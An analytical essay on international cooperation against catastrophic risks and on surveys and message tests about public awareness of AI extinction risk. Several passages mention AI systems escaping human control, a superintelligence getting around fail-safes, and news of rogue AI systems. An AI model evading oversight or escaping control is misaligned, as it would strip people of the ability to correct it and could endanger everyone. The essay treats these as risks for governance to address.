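The economist Scott Barrett (not the Barrett of Baum and Barrett) analysed this problem in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He is fairly optimistic about single projects like the one above, which either happen or don't. Several countries jointly pay for the particle physics laboratory CERN, for example. Such cooperation can work in the project above because if four countries agree to pay 2.5 each, each gains 0.5, and none can leave without ending the project. The remaining three would each have to pay more than the 3 they would receive. The other six countries gain 3 each without paying, so there may be a long argument about which four should pay.

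Cooperation is harder when every country has to act. Suppose each of ten countries can take its own measure, which costs it 10 and gives every country a benefit of 3.

| Countries that act | Gain to each country that acts | Gain to each country that doesn't | Gain to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

If all ten states act, any one of them can gain 7 by stopping. The other nine could threaten to stop too, but they would each lose 17 by carrying out the threat, so nobody would believe it. A group of four can make the same threat credibly, because if one left, the other three would each lose 1 by carrying on. Their agreement would probably last, but it would achieve only 80 of a possible 200.

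Barrett argues that a punishment for leaving an agreement has to be both severe and credible, and that this becomes harder as the number of countries grows. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries went ahead without it. Two countries have an easier task because each can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

A well-designed treaty can change countries' incentives. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cover the extra costs developing countries would face in giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. Countries that refused to join faced trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, ask whether trade could support other cooperation, since countries have less to gain from free-riding on trade agreements. They find that linking trade to a public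 good creates at best a coordination game, in which a country wants to take part if it expects enough others to. That would still be a big improvement on the situation in the table above, where every country does better by not acting, whatever the others do.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Threats also differ in whose efforts count. Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. Countries will make the cheapest cuts for their own benefit, but they stop too early because each ignores the benefit to the rest. Cuts in one country can also push polluting industries into another. Barrett thinks agreements on clean technology might work better than limits on emissions, because once enough countries have adopted a technology, it may be in the others' interest to adopt it too, without any enforcement.

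Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least to control it. Smallpox killed 1.5–2 million people in 1967, and the eradication programme then cost about $100 million more than continued control would have. Eradication has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were 459 times the costs. Rich countries could stop vaccinating, and poor countries no longer lost people to the disease. The last infected country also had a strong reason to eliminate smallpox, since it could then stop vaccinating too. The main difficulty was that some poor countries couldn't afford their part, so they needed help more than threats.

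The incentives are worse for defence against bioterrorism, which is also a weakest-link problem. A country that stops an attack at home receives only a fraction of the global benefit, and it can't rely on other countries to do the same. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Governments may also hide outbreaks. China kept SARS secret at first, and the international rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

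Barrett's Carnegie Council talk *Why Cooperate?* (2007) uses asteroids, polio and climate change to show how much the incentives to cooperate vary between threats. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everybody. If one country would gain more than the mission's entire cost, it may well pay for it alone. There is still a danger that several capable countries will each wait for another to act.

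Cooperation on asteroids has worked fairly well. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes the response to the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers put its chance of hitting Earth above 1%, which was enough to activate the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group with more than 70 signatories. The network shared its data with governments and arranged more observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025. This tested only the warning system, since nobody had to decide who would launch a spacecraft or pay for it.

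### Where nuclear weapons and AI fit

The United States and Russia hold well over 90% of all nuclear warheads, so reducing the number is close to the easy case with two countries. But the history of their agreements is discouraging. Both have withdrawn from many of their earlier arms treaties, and New START, the last one limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is more like a weakest-link problem, but only loosely, because one more nuclear-armed state increases the danger without making everyone else's restraint worthless.

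Barrett's scheme also assumes that countries agree on what counts as a benefit. Governments that believe in deterrence think their nuclear weapons keep them safe, so they may see disarmament as a danger. The Austrian disarmament official Alexander Kmentt opposes deterrence. In an interview in *How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network handbook (Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, 2025), he says it is idealistic to expect deterrence to hold indefinitely while the world waits for perfect conditions to disarm.

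AI is harder to classify. If one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, safety would seem to depend on the least careful developer able to build one. Some people hope instead for a best-shot solution, in which the first safe superintelligence protects everyone from later, dangerous ones, but Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote in TIME in November 2024 that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. Safety research is a best-shot good in a more limited sense, because a single discovery could help every developer, but only if they all use it.

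A simple calculation suggests that AI risk can resemble both emissions and a weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 4.9%, and it falls by nearly a percentage point if any one of them cuts its own risk to 0.1%. At this stage, everyone's efforts count about equally, as they do with emissions. If four of the five make the cut, the total falls to 1.4%, and most of that comes from the fifth developer, which is now the weakest link.

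Incentives make cooperation on AI harder than it was on smallpox. The last country with smallpox wanted to get rid of it, but the last developer still building dangerous AI might expect to gain a huge advantage over those that had stopped. An agreement on AI may therefore need nearly everyone who can build such systems to take part, while giving each of them a reason to cheat. Few countries can build the most advanced systems today, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger for now, but it would cover less if such systems became cheap to build.

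### What exists for each threat

States have mostly made separate arrangements for each hazard. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024), a survey first written in 2019, describes these arrangements as fragmented, with no central body to coordinate responses or look for new dangers. The table compares four of the main arrangements as they stood in 2025, except that the figures for the biological weapons treaty are older.

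| Arrangement | Members | Verification | Staff or budget | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly every state, but not India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites | Relies on the IAEA's staff | Nobody enforces the recognised nuclear powers' promise to disarm |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every state | None | Three or four staff, US$1.4 million | No reliable way to find out whether a state is cheating |
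| Paris Agreement | Nearly every state, though the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave | States report their own emissions and experts review the reports | Relies on the UN climate secretariat | States choose their own targets and pay no penalty for missing them |
| UN and summit processes on AI | Varies | None | No inspectors | No binding limits on dangerous development |

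The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year, which can inspect a member that others suspect of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation, even though an engineered pathogen could spread around the world and a chemical weapon can't. This is partly due to neglect, but biological inspections are also harder because the same laboratories and equipment can serve medicine or weapons. Talks on a verification system failed in the early 2000s.

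The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia became the first to do so in 2022, when it accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention. The council rejected its request for an investigation, largely because Russia had little evidence. Sundaram and Mani note that Russia's permanent seat on the council complicated the case. Russia, or any other permanent member, would veto even a well-founded complaint against itself.

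The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem. It recognises five nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. The council has acted against the spread of nuclear weapons but has never enforced the five powers' duty to disarm. Frustrated governments agreed a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright. It had 68 full members by November 2022, none of which had nuclear weapons.

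Countries were slow to cooperate on natural pandemics too, even though they had binding rules. Many governments had only partly applied the International Health Regulations when Covid-19 arrived, and most responded more or less independently. The World Health Organization (WHO) could declare an emergency, but its recommendations weren't binding. Negotiators needed more than three years to agree on the text of a new pandemic treaty. The WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogens, and the benefits of research on them, to a later annex.

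Governments have met often to discuss AI but have taken on very few obligations. Britain, South Korea and France held summits between 2023 and 2025, and several governments set up institutes to test advanced models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, which can advise governments but cannot restrict them. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that existing regulation covers matters such as privacy, consumer safety and cybersecurity, but not the existential threat.

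Rivalry between states affects even non-binding initiatives. The United States led a declaration on military AI in 2023 that Russia and China did not sign. Diplomats told Kinninmont and colleagues that neither country was likely to sign any American-led initiative on AI, whatever it contained. The BRICS group, which includes both countries, was preparing its own initiative.

### Attempts to cover several threats at once

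The Global Priorities Project hoped in 2017 that the commitment to future generations behind the Paris Agreement would extend to all existential risks. So far, the UN's work across different threats has mostly produced analysis. In 2023, its disaster risk office and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, published a briefing note on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes. They also commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani, who doubt that governance prepares for anything so extreme, even in the better-governed areas of biosecurity and nuclear weapons. This work gives officials a common vocabulary they need, but no money or authority.

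In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General to work out how the UN could convene "emergency platforms" in response to shocks that affect many countries and parts of society at once. A platform would bring governments, UN agencies and others together for a limited time. The Secretary-General's original proposal covered shocks including pandemics, the release of a biological agent, large-scale cyberattacks and unforeseen dangers.

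A platform that convenes governments to respond to any catastrophe is a sensible design, since planners don't need to know in advance which one will happen. Its weakness is that it can't make governments do anything. If major grain exporters closed their borders after a volcanic eruption, the platform could only ask them to reopen.

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a single binding treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. One reason was that these technologies are likely to merge. If an AI designed a pathogen, for example, it would be unclear which of two separate treaties applied. A broad treaty could also add new technologies as they appeared, without years of negotiation.

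Wilson thought every state should join, because dangerous research can move to wherever the rules are weakest. When the United States considered banning human cloning, the physicist Richard Seed threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan instead.

Wilson's proposed treaty would apply before anyone had proved a danger. A body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk was above an acceptable level. If so, all members would have to regulate the technology or ban it until researchers knew more, and its developers would have to address the concern before they could continue. If nobody could estimate the probability, states would have to take any steps that would prevent the worst case at modest cost, such as requiring a fail-safe mechanism for any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

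That example shows how difficult the rule would be to apply. Nobody has shown how to build a fail-safe that a superintelligence could not get around, so there may be no modestly priced precaution to take. Wilson also explains why the world would be better off if every state joined, but says less about why each state would join. By joining, a country that leads in one of these technologies would give a foreign panel the power to stop its research. The Montreal Protocol dealt with reluctant countries through payments and trade restrictions, and a treaty like Wilson's would probably need both.

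The treaty would also need an organization to host it. Wilson thought the UN or the WHO could do this. A later article at the IEET, a technology ethics institute, considered the UN Environment Programme, which already works on biosafety, nanotechnology and geoengineering. But engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its mandate, so the article suggested that a new body might be best.

### A treaty for AI alone

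The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty is much narrower. In the version Barten published in TIME, its members would include at least the United States and China. They would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had arrived. Development could continue until then, which makes the treaty easier to accept for people who think the danger is distant.

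Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked out a fuller version after reviewing other proposals. It would impose some duties from the start:

- AI safety institutes would set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and revise it over time.
- Public auditors with access to a model's inner workings would test every model above the threshold during its development.
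- Other auditors would check the developer's security and management.
- Cloud computing companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they used.
- If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause its development.

The unacceptable risk that triggers a pause could come from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. For example, a model could trigger a pause by giving too much help to someone making a biological weapon. The treaty would therefore reduce more than one existential risk, even though it covers only one technology.

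Computation is a convenient trigger because advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. But it is only a rough sign of danger, and better algorithms steadily reduce how much computation a given ability requires. Thresholds in other proposed international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold.

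Other countries would want proof that everyone was complying. Customs and financial records are the easiest way to follow shipments of chips. Satellites can look for data centres, and inspectors can visit them. Devices built into the chips could report each chip's location and activity, but such devices need more research and might require replacing chips already in use.

The tests are a bigger problem than the chips. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it does. These standards differ greatly when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. The treaty might stop most advanced training immediately if developers have to prove safety, but very little until too late if the institutes have to prove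 danger. Negotiators would have to choose between these standards before anyone could say how strict the treaty was.

Barten suggested in TIME that developers could continue if they showed that a model's risk of escaping control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. Nobody can currently measure such a small risk. A limit for each model would also not limit the total risk. If fifty models were exactly at the limit and their risks were independent, the total risk would be 0.1% a year. Over a century, that would be almost 10%, about the same as Ord's estimate of the entire existential risk from AI.

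### One body or several specialised ones

Wilson's treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty illustrate a wider disagreement about whether one international body should deal with all these threats. The idea of a single authority is older. In the 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the UN, or something like it, to become a world government in all matters of war and peace, with no vetoes.

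Part of the case for a single body is that specialised bodies miss links between threats. Smallpox may have been eradicated only because Sudan's civil war paused, and the WHO had no authority over that war. Somebody also has to notice when a measure against one threat makes another worse, and deal with threats that no other body covers. Rhodes and Kemp found that solar geoengineering was largely or completely neglected, although a single country might be able to attempt it.

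If a single body handled all the threats, a quarrel over one could more easily block work on the others. Russia and the United States, for instance, might refuse to discuss pandemics until they had settled a dispute about missiles. Kinninmont and colleagues recommend that governments make progress on one issue even while they are in conflict over others. The counterargument is that a wider agenda allows bargains, such as a concession on AI in return for money for clean energy. The Montreal Protocol did benefit from payments and trade restrictions, but its members added them to a treaty about a single problem and didn't need to merge it with other environmental treaties.

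An agreement between the United States and China on AI would involve few negotiators but would leave out most of the people whose lives are at stake. A universal body would have a better claim to speak for them, but it could also frighten them. Some conspiracy theorists already believe that elites invent threats such as pandemics to justify a world government. A more serious worry is that a global authority would answer to citizens less directly than national governments do, and one strong enough to stop every dangerous project might be very hard to remove if it became tyrannical. A lasting global tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, which is a strong objection to Russell's plan.

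Asteroid defence offers a better model for legitimacy. A small group of space agencies that can contribute to a mission does the technical planning. The group is connected to a UN committee that any member state can join, and the committee's recommendations go to the General Assembly. The states with the necessary skills do most of the work, but all states have some say. This is easier for asteroids than for AI because nobody gains an advantage from letting an asteroid hit Earth. Still, a few powers that sign an AI treaty could report to a wider forum in the same way.

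Separate institutions duplicate work. A UN plan for responding to a biological attack involved more than a dozen organisations, including Interpol, the WHO and the UN's counter-terrorism office. A single body would not remove the need for most of them, because police officers and doctors would still have different jobs. But it could reduce duplication across disasters, such as three organisations preparing separate plans for feeding people after a nuclear winter, a large asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption.

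How quickly states can respond under a treaty probably depends more on what the treaty allows experts to decide than on how many threats it covers. Some researchers think governments should revise computation thresholds for AI every couple of months. A conference of all member states could not do that, but a specialised institute could if the treaty gave it the authority. Wilson's treaty would allow a faster response to a completely new technology, as long as the members had agreed in advance to accept the experts' judgement. They might not agree to that for a technology they had never seen.

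Kinninmont and colleagues list five obstacles to reducing existential risks: competition between states, resistance from vested interests, short-term thinking, badly adapted bureaucracies, and denial and disinformation. A single overarching body would help most with the bureaucratic problems. It might counter short-term thinking a little, if its staff had the time and security to look decades ahead. It would do almost nothing about competition between states or vested interests, and it could give people who spread disinformation more material. Kinninmont and colleagues see the logic of a comprehensive approach but think a patchwork of overlapping and sometimes competing initiatives is more likely.

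Linked specialised regimes therefore seem a better aim than a single authority. Prevention needs different members and powers for each threat, as Barrett's scheme suggests. An AI agreement could start with two countries, but a system for reporting outbreaks needs every country. The case for a joint approach is much stronger for resilience, including food, supplies and emergency communication. The emergency platform could become the basis for this if governments gave it stocks and firm commitments as well as meetings.

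Links between the bodies that handle different threats also require staff at each of them. An AI safety institute that discovers a model could help design a pathogen should be able to warn the body responsible for biological weapons. That body is tiny, and enlarging it to the size of its chemical weapons counterpart would cost roughly €70 million a year. States could do this without first agreeing on whether the world needs one authority or several.

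## What the public knows about existential risk, and what messages change

States could enlarge the biological weapons body or sign an AI treaty without waiting for voters to ask, but campaigners who want to inform the public think states are more likely to act if voters know about the dangers. When the Existential Risk Observatory started work in Amsterdam in 2021, it predicted that wider awareness would bring more talent, funding and institutes to the field. It also expected existential risk to become a higher priority and the response to be more robust because people would try more varied approaches.

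### From exposure to action

That prediction depends on a chain that runs from exposure to a message about a threat, through awareness, concern and salience (a high rank among political issues), to action, such as voting differently, giving money or changing career.

The predicted benefits of informing the public about existential risk depend on very different numbers of people responding. A research institute needs a few dozen staff and perhaps one rich donor, none of whom has to be typical of the public. Making a threat a national priority takes millions of people who care about it more than about most other issues.

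The Observatory's first target was a rise of at least 25% in the number of articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by the end of March 2022. Article counts measure only exposure, and they measure it roughly because readers skip much of what a newspaper prints. The Observatory also considered whether publicity might cause panic or crowd out other issues, but saw little sign of either in social media reactions to earlier books and articles. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) later found no such crowding out in the case of AI.

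### How many Americans think of AI

Since December 2022 the Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so people who name it have thought of it themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

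| Survey | Share who named AI | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | 29–39% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for a random sample of 300, the size the Observatory gives for its surveys. Chance could easily explain the small rise between 2023 and 2024, but not the rise from 7% to 34%. The 10-point increase during 2026 is probably real too, though its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points.

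The Observatory also thinks the rise is speeding up, because awareness grew by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 and by 10 points in less than a year after that. This is much less certain, since both comparisons depend on the December 2025 figure. If the true share that month was 28%, which is within the range, awareness grew at about the same pace before and after.

Sampling error aside, the participants may not represent the public, because they come from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. A reader of an earlier Existential Risk Observatory study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

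This matters because concern has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. On those figures, concern would have risen by 9 points in a sample split evenly between the two groups, and by 14 points in one that was three-quarters liberal. The Observatory's surveys may therefore exaggerate the national rise, although concern probably did rise.

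Someone can also know that AI might cause extinction and still be counted as unaware because they think three other threats are likelier. The question therefore measures both what people know and how they rank threats. For example, if fear of pandemics faded after Covid-19, more people could have listed AI without learning anything new about it.

Otto Barten, the Observatory's founder, calls the method rough and trusts the trend more than any single figure. Some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. Barten suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused the latest increase. If so, events contributed more to it than campaigns did, but the surveys can't be used to separate their effects.

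### Why polls rank the threats differently

Other polls cover more threats and produce different rankings. In *British public perception of existential risks*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question and weighted the answers to match the population. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll, Americans rated their concern about each of nine possible causes.

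| Threat | Elsey and Moss: named without a list, Britain | YouGov 2025: chosen from a list, US | YouGov 2023: at least somewhat concerned, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 66% |
| Climate change | 58% | 34% | 52% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 26% | 53% |
| Asteroids (for Britain, all cosmic events) | 25% | 22% | 37% |
| AI | 9% | 16% | Between 42% and 52% |

Some of these differences reflect the countries and dates, but the question format matters too. Elsey and Moss compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people also chose from a list. About 17% chose AI there, nearly twice the share who thought of it unprompted. Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted (58%).

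Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while people given a list typically chose about two. The open survey should therefore have produced higher figures for every threat, which makes the lower figure for AI more striking. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

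The ranking also depends on how risks are grouped. Climate change ranked first in Britain partly because Elsey and Moss counted nuclear weapons separately from other kinds of war. When they combined war and weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people had named at least one of them, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems.

A limit of three answers can reverse the differences between political groups. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. Yet by September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Opinion may have shifted between the polls, and the later question covered all of AI's risks. But in 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so more Democrats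 had only two answers left. Elsey and Moss offer the same explanation for why voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, were the most likely to name AI.

The wording of questions about a single threat matters at least as much. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Six months earlier, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that only 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. News about rogue AI systems in the months between may explain part of the gap. But it is also easier to be concerned that something could happen than that it will. People who say they are "concerned" may also mean either that a catastrophe is likely or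 only that it would be terrible.

A headline that most people fear extinction from AI and a headline that few do can therefore both be accurate. The open-ended question best measures what comes to mind, while the separate ratings are better for comparing how much each threat worries people. Neither measures how much people want their government to do.

### Belief without priority

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend much more on preventing human extinction, but saw it as one of several important issues. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but Americans thought the chance would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority.

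A campaign would therefore have to raise the typical estimate sixfold before people put extinction first. Coleman and colleagues also gave people reasons to rank the issue differently, and found that this hardly changed their views. But an issue can get more money without being everyone's highest priority, and the participants already favoured spending more.

The 5% figure probably isn't a firm belief, since most people have had little reason to think of a number before a researcher asks for one. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier American survey in which the median estimate for extinction from AI alone was about 15% by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction than all causes combined, so these medians must partly reflect who took the surveys and how the researchers asked.

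Even a strong belief in the danger may have little effect on political priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

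That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction was likely and also considered AI a top issue. They are roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, and 6% of all voters considered AI a top issue. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to consider it a top issue.

Saying that these voters "don't care" about AI is too harsh. Someone who can choose only two issues might care a great deal about AI and still pick the cost of living and health care. Others may think the government can't do anything about AI. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

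People's moral judgements about extinction seem easier to influence. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied Parfit's comparison of a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. Without the prompt, people focused on the deaths and suffering, which are nearly as great if a few people survive. A message about the lost future might change how bad people think extinction would be, but the results of Coleman and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would change their priorities much.

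### What people think after an article or a talk

The Observatory's main evidence that messages work comes from a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people. Each group answered questions about extinction, read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and then answered the questions again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

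Georgiadis also measured whether people added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list. On average, 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Videos raised the estimated chance of extinction more than articles did. The best item probably did work better than the worst, but with 50 people per survey, the samples are too small to rank the others reliably.

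The study had no control group. People who have just read that AI might kill everyone can guess what answer the researcher expects when the same question appears again. Some people would also change their answer the second time even if they had read nothing in between. The researcher could have measured how much of the change came from repeating the question by giving a control group an unrelated article to read.

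The 40% figure is especially unreliable because it counts people who moved AI up their list without subtracting those who moved it down. If carelessness alone led 10% of people to move it up and 10% to move it down, the measure would record a 10% success rate for an article with no effect. The average estimate is the better of the two results because increases and decreases can cancel out.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* describes a follow-up in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven more articles and videos. This time participants also rated their concern on a scale from 0 to 10. An article in *The Economist* and a CNN video each raised average concern by 1.5 points, while a Fox News article raised it by 0.9 and a Fox News video by 0.7. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist* and CNN, compared with about 58% for Fox News.

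The Observatory infers that messages from trusted outlets are more effective. That is plausible, but the items also differed in length, argument and speaker. A *Time* article by the well-known AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the estimated chance of extinction by 11 points, while one in the same magazine by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Trust in the outlet can't explain that difference. Researchers could isolate the effect of trust by showing everyone the same text and varying only the name of the outlet.

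A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who is not the Wilson behind the treaty on emerging technologies, found similar results with a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. After reading it, 52% of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. So even short texts can change the answers people give right after reading them.

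A live event had a smaller average effect on an audience that was already worried. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

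The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median moved from the 40–60% answer to the 60–80% answer, which makes the shift look larger than it was because each answer covers a wide range.

People who had previously heard only a little about the topic changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

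These results are weak evidence about the general public, since everyone had chosen to attend an event about extinction. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. As in the Observatory's studies, there was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to seem persuaded. One of the two researchers also did the persuading. Still, a two-sided discussion is a harder test than a single article, and it moved newcomers further than the average participant in Georgiadis's study.

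### Whether the effect lasts

A change of opinion that disappears within a week is unlikely to affect an election or a career. Neither the Observatory nor the Harvard researchers questioned their participants again, so their studies measure only immediate effects. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of the measured effects persisted. If that applied here, the 6.8-point increase would shrink to 3.4 points, but nobody has checked this with her participants.

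Before the Harvard event, survey respondents who had read or heard a great deal about the danger gave estimates similar to those of respondents who had heard only a little. If each encounter with the argument permanently raised people's estimates by several points, the well-informed group should have started higher. The effects may fade, or later counterarguments may cancel them out. Alternatively, newcomers who go to such an event may be unusually worried to begin with. This evidence is indirect and comes from too few people to support much of a conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that the 12-point increase lasted.

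The Observatory's national series doesn't settle the question either. A steady rise in awareness could come from lasting effects, or from a steady increase in news coverage that people soon forget. Surveying the same people repeatedly would distinguish between these explanations, but the Observatory uses a separate sample for each survey.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to campaigning on extinction. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

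Participants compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. A message that people often picked as the most compelling got a high score, and one picked as most and least compelling equally often scored zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

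Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages on the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

People saw each message more than 3,500 times in total, which is enough for this kind of test. But the scores only show how the messages compare with each other, because every question has one winner and one loser. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people, and the jobs message would still come first even if none of them could get anyone to sign a petition. The test did not include a group that saw no message, and it did not record whether anybody acted.

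Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One mental health message, in which a user says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Better-written messages might likewise improve the result for existential risk, though they would have to improve it a lot to match the result for jobs.

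Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score with three findings from psychology. Reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with problems they can relate to their own lives. The message test did not examine these explanations, and its results fit them imperfectly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are deadly and remote from daily life, did better than messages about inequality and mental health.

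People may therefore respond better to warnings about a catastrophe with a human culprit than to warnings about one caused by an uncontrolled machine. The Quinnipiac poll is consistent with this, finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A campaign on existential risk could begin with engineered pandemics or cyberweapons and still address some of the gravest dangers.

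Messages about jobs scored highest, but they may lead to less political action than messages about children, which came second. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children had more consistent scores and appealed to supporters of both parties.

Search data give some support for the emphasis on familiar harms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Unlike survey answers, searches record what people do, but searching takes far less effort than contacting a representative. The data also predate the 2026 news about rogue AI, which may have made the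 danger seem less abstract.

### How these findings fit together

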